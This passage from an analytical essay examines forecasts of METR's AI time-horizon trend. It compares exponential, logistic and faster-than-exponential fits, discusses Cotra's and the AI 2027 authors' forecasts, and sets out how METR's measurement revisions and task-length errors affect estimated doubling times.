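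The result of the hindcast also depends on its end date. Claude Opus 4.5, released ten weeks before Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The seven-month trend predicts 2.0 to 2.4 hours for Opus 4.5's release date, which is less than half the estimate but within its wide interval. A forecaster who ran the test in December 2025 therefore could not have rejected the seven-month trend.

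In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend from Opus 4.5 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours.

Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, conceded that the forecast already looked much too conservative. In February, with ten months still to go, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, half of the forecast 24. Doubling every seven months from there would bring the horizon to 35 hours by the end of December, and doubling every four months would bring it to 78.

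She was basing her concession on one very noisy estimate, and she said she didn't take the 12 hours literally. But she had other evidence. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

Expectations could also be too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled arguments for very fast progress that might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The best model then, GPT-5, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. He estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days so far in 2025 and every 185 days in 2024. METR had given 104 days for the 2024 models, so even the growth rate for a single past year was uncertain by almost a factor of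 two.

Because of the faster pace, time horizons are already ahead of METR's own long-range projection. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend and gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for reaching a horizon of 167 hours, a month of working time. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, and even if it doubled only every seven months from then, it would reach 167 hours by April 2028.

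### A logistic with its inflection in June 2025

On February 9, 2026, days after Opus 4.6 came out, Ge and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published the main case for a slowdown. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, which would mean that growth in minutes per month had already peaked.

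A logistic reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling can be estimated by doubling the time horizons METR measured around that date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, lists 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Half the ceiling was therefore about 100 minutes, and the full ceiling about 200 minutes (3 hours 20 minutes).

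| Model | When METR published the estimate | Horizon | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | about 12 hours | 3.6 times |

Seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR had published a horizon estimate above the ceiling, but the estimate's interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes, too low to rule out the ceiling. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, which is high enough to rule it out.

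Ge and colleagues had good reason to think that their curve fitted well. They scored each curve by its mean squared error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Their logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |

But Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the data used to fit the curves, and METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms, not minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the comparison isn't fair.

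Scoring in minutes also gives the early models almost no influence. A logistic with a ceiling of 200 minutes, the same inflection date and the right value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives GPT-4 a horizon of 11 seconds. GPT-4's estimated horizon was 4 minutes, about 20 times as long, but in minutes the error is smaller than the typical error. The same curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.00003 seconds. A backcast scored in logarithms would have ruled out the logistic without data from Opus 4.6.

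The failure of this fit rules out a ceiling of about three hours, but not a much higher one. If the horizon followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, a 12-hour horizon would be only 0.6% below the matching exponential, a gap too small to detect in METR's data.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with a reason for the slowdown. It treats a system's horizon as the product of two capabilities:

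horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base term represents pretraining and other ordinary training, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason at length. Each follows its own logistic curve. In the fit, base capability reached its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

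The paper supports the idea with a theorem about a product of *k* logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. On a logarithmic axis, the product's growth rate is the sum of the components' growth rates. If each component grows at about 1 per unit of time until its inflection point and then stops, a product of three grows at 3, then 2, then 1, then not at all. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds that follow this pattern.

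The theorem explains how a series of technologies could sustain growth for a while and then run out. It fits the history of time horizons less well, because a product of this kind slows at every inflection point, whereas growth in horizons held steady for years and then sped up. The fitted version avoids this problem by having reasoning arrive late. Chip density also rose in successive S-curves, but each new one arrived in time to replace the last. A product with a fixed number of components levels off by construction, so the forecast depends on whether researchers will find another advance as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say this and leave the judgement to people who know the field.

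They say they want to show how fragile the existing forecasts are, not to predict a plateau, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The quick failure of their own forecast supports their point, since the curve fit the in-sample data well and gave a precise inflection date but still predicted poorly.

### Curves that fit equally well

In 2026, Jonas Moss reanalyzed METR's data using a Bayesian form of item response theory, letting AI ability follow a linear, quadratic, power-law or saturating path over time. All four fitted the data about equally well, which supports uncertainty about the trend without assuming a particular ceiling. Ability in this model is on a logarithmic scale, so the linear path means exponential growth in the horizon, while the saturating path means that growth eventually stops.

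Curves that fit past data almost equally well can give very different forecasts. As an invented example, suppose that 14 models are spread evenly over six years, and that each one's time horizon lies about half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, above or below a smooth trend. An analyst fits a straight line with an added bend to the logarithms of the time horizons. Changing the bend by two standard errors in either direction moves the end of the fitted curve by only 0.6 doublings, but it moves the forecast for three years later by 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten. Determining the curve's shape would require a much longer or much less noisy record.

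Epoch AI's hindcast of eight curves found that time horizons had accelerated, but none of those curves could level off, so this finding doesn't conflict with Moss's result. Nguyen and Fithian's work gives another reason to believe in the acceleration. Their account of task difficulty implies that steady improvement should have looked like a slowdown once models' time horizons passed 30 minutes. But growth was faster after OpenAI's o1 reached 39 minutes in December 2024 than it had been before.

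### AI 2027 and faster-than-exponential growth

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, gave considerable weight to the time horizon growing faster than exponentially. In its forecasting model for this case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months, the following ones take 4.1, 3.6, 3.3 and so on. Any number of doublings would fit within 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years.

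In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal criticised the model at length, arguing in part that a backcast from it poorly matched the horizons of older AI systems.

The result depends on which parts of the model the analyst runs backward. Using only the shrinking doubling times works quite well. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, with earlier doublings taking 5.0 months, 5.6 months and so on, this method gives time horizons of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 6.5 seconds for GPT-2. The GPT-4 figure is almost exactly right, and the GPT-2 figure is two or three times too high, which is a small error after six years. But *AI 2027*'s model also assumed that AI was giving researchers increasing help. Including that assumption makes past progress slower still, so the model overestimates the capabilities of older AIs.

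The scenario's authors accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the shape of the curve, which they had based mainly on arguments about the future rather than on its fit to past data. One argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less additional skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

This is a reasonable defence against the backcast. A curve that starts to bend upward in 2025 implies nothing about 2019, so old data can neither refute nor support it. The case for the curve therefore rests entirely on the arguments about skill. It is useful to ask, before running a backcast, whether the forecaster thinks the same process applied in the earlier period.

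Later measurements provide a fairer test. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that *AI 2027*'s graph put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August. Opus 4.6, released shortly after the end of 2025, had an 80% horizon of just over an hour, so the graph's figure was almost four times too high. But the same model's 50% horizon was far above the seven-month trend. The choice of success rate therefore affects whether progress looks faster or slower than expected.

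Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have since become more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they infer from METR's study of Anthropic that AI is speeding up research five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. That forecast relies on METR's attribution of most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, which is the least certain part of the study, and it doesn't test the time-horizon curve.

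In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues the opposite, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He estimates that at an 80% success rate, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as on Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

Large ratios are not surprising in themselves, because METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. It has also found that AI does worse on messy tasks, such as those with vague instructions, scarce resources or a changing environment. None of METR's tasks scored above 8 on its 0-to-16 messiness scale, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged.

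Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than either forecast implied. If that continues, the exponential trend in METR's tasks will be a poor guide to AI's usefulness in research. But in Kwa and colleagues' data, success rates on messier and cleaner tasks rose at similar speeds, though that comparison covered only 2023 and 2024, and only moderately messy tasks. Naam's comparison also covers only four months, and it relies on time horizons converted from ECI scores because METR had not measured the newest models directly.

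### How the measure changed

A hindcast of time horizons has to compare estimates that METR made with different tasks and methods. The first revision, Time Horizon 1.1, came out in January 2026 with 228 tasks and made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and it warned that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. It also did not re-estimate any model from before 2023, so the old and new growth rates cannot be compared over the whole period.

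*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, interpreted the revision as showing that growth in time horizons had risen from about 3.3-fold a year to 10-fold, a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizeable share of their compute on reinforcement learning and could no longer increase that share as quickly.

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every success curve slightly too flat. The flatter curves raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend too steep. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about 39 days of progress if horizons double every four months.

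Other choices matter more. In a follow-up analysis, METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 under several alternatives.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Use private tasks only | Falls from 12.0 hours to 7.2 |
| Use another reasonable success curve | Falls by up to 35% |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Falls by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
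| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | Falls from 12 hours to 9 |

The last row is perverse because the model has a better record but a shorter horizon. The curve in METR's method fits poorly when a strong model occasionally fails a trivial task. Such failures flatten the curve, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. Removing them makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

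The four-month forecast for Opus 4.6 is 6 to 7 hours, which is close to the estimate of 7.2 hours from private tasks only but about half the estimate from all tasks. The seven-month trend is too low for both estimates. METR suspects that the estimates differ because the model is especially good at a few research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks.

Errors in task length make it particularly hard to detect a change in the growth rate of time horizons. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true values. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models most, so part of the recent acceleration could be an artefact.

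ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about how long the tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time can stay nearly the same when the horizons shift because an error shared by every model doesn't change the slope of the trend.

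Errors in task times change the slope of the trend if they grow or shrink with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. Kwa and colleagues found a clear example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose task times are annotators' guesses. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks. The annotators had underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which made weaker models look worse and growth look faster.

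By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too short to measure the strongest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task in the collection was longer than about 30 hours, and a reliable estimate of a model's horizon requires many tasks around that length that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Cotra's forecast is also hard to score on the original scale, because her median of 24 hours is above the 16-hour limit.

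Any test for a ceiling has a similar problem. If horizons had levelled off at 30 hours in the summer of 2026, METR could not have used its tasks to distinguish that from continued doubling.

METR published new evaluations on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them as evidence on whether AI is accelerating AI research. They also state, in the rest of the title, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. This counts against Ge and colleagues' projection of a levelling-off from July 2026, although four months is too little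 time to be sure.

The update also includes tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If no model passes a kind of task, METR can't calculate a 50% horizon for it, and there is no trend to extend. The record of exponential growth therefore covers work at which AI systems already succeed some of the time, and a computer can check most of that work.
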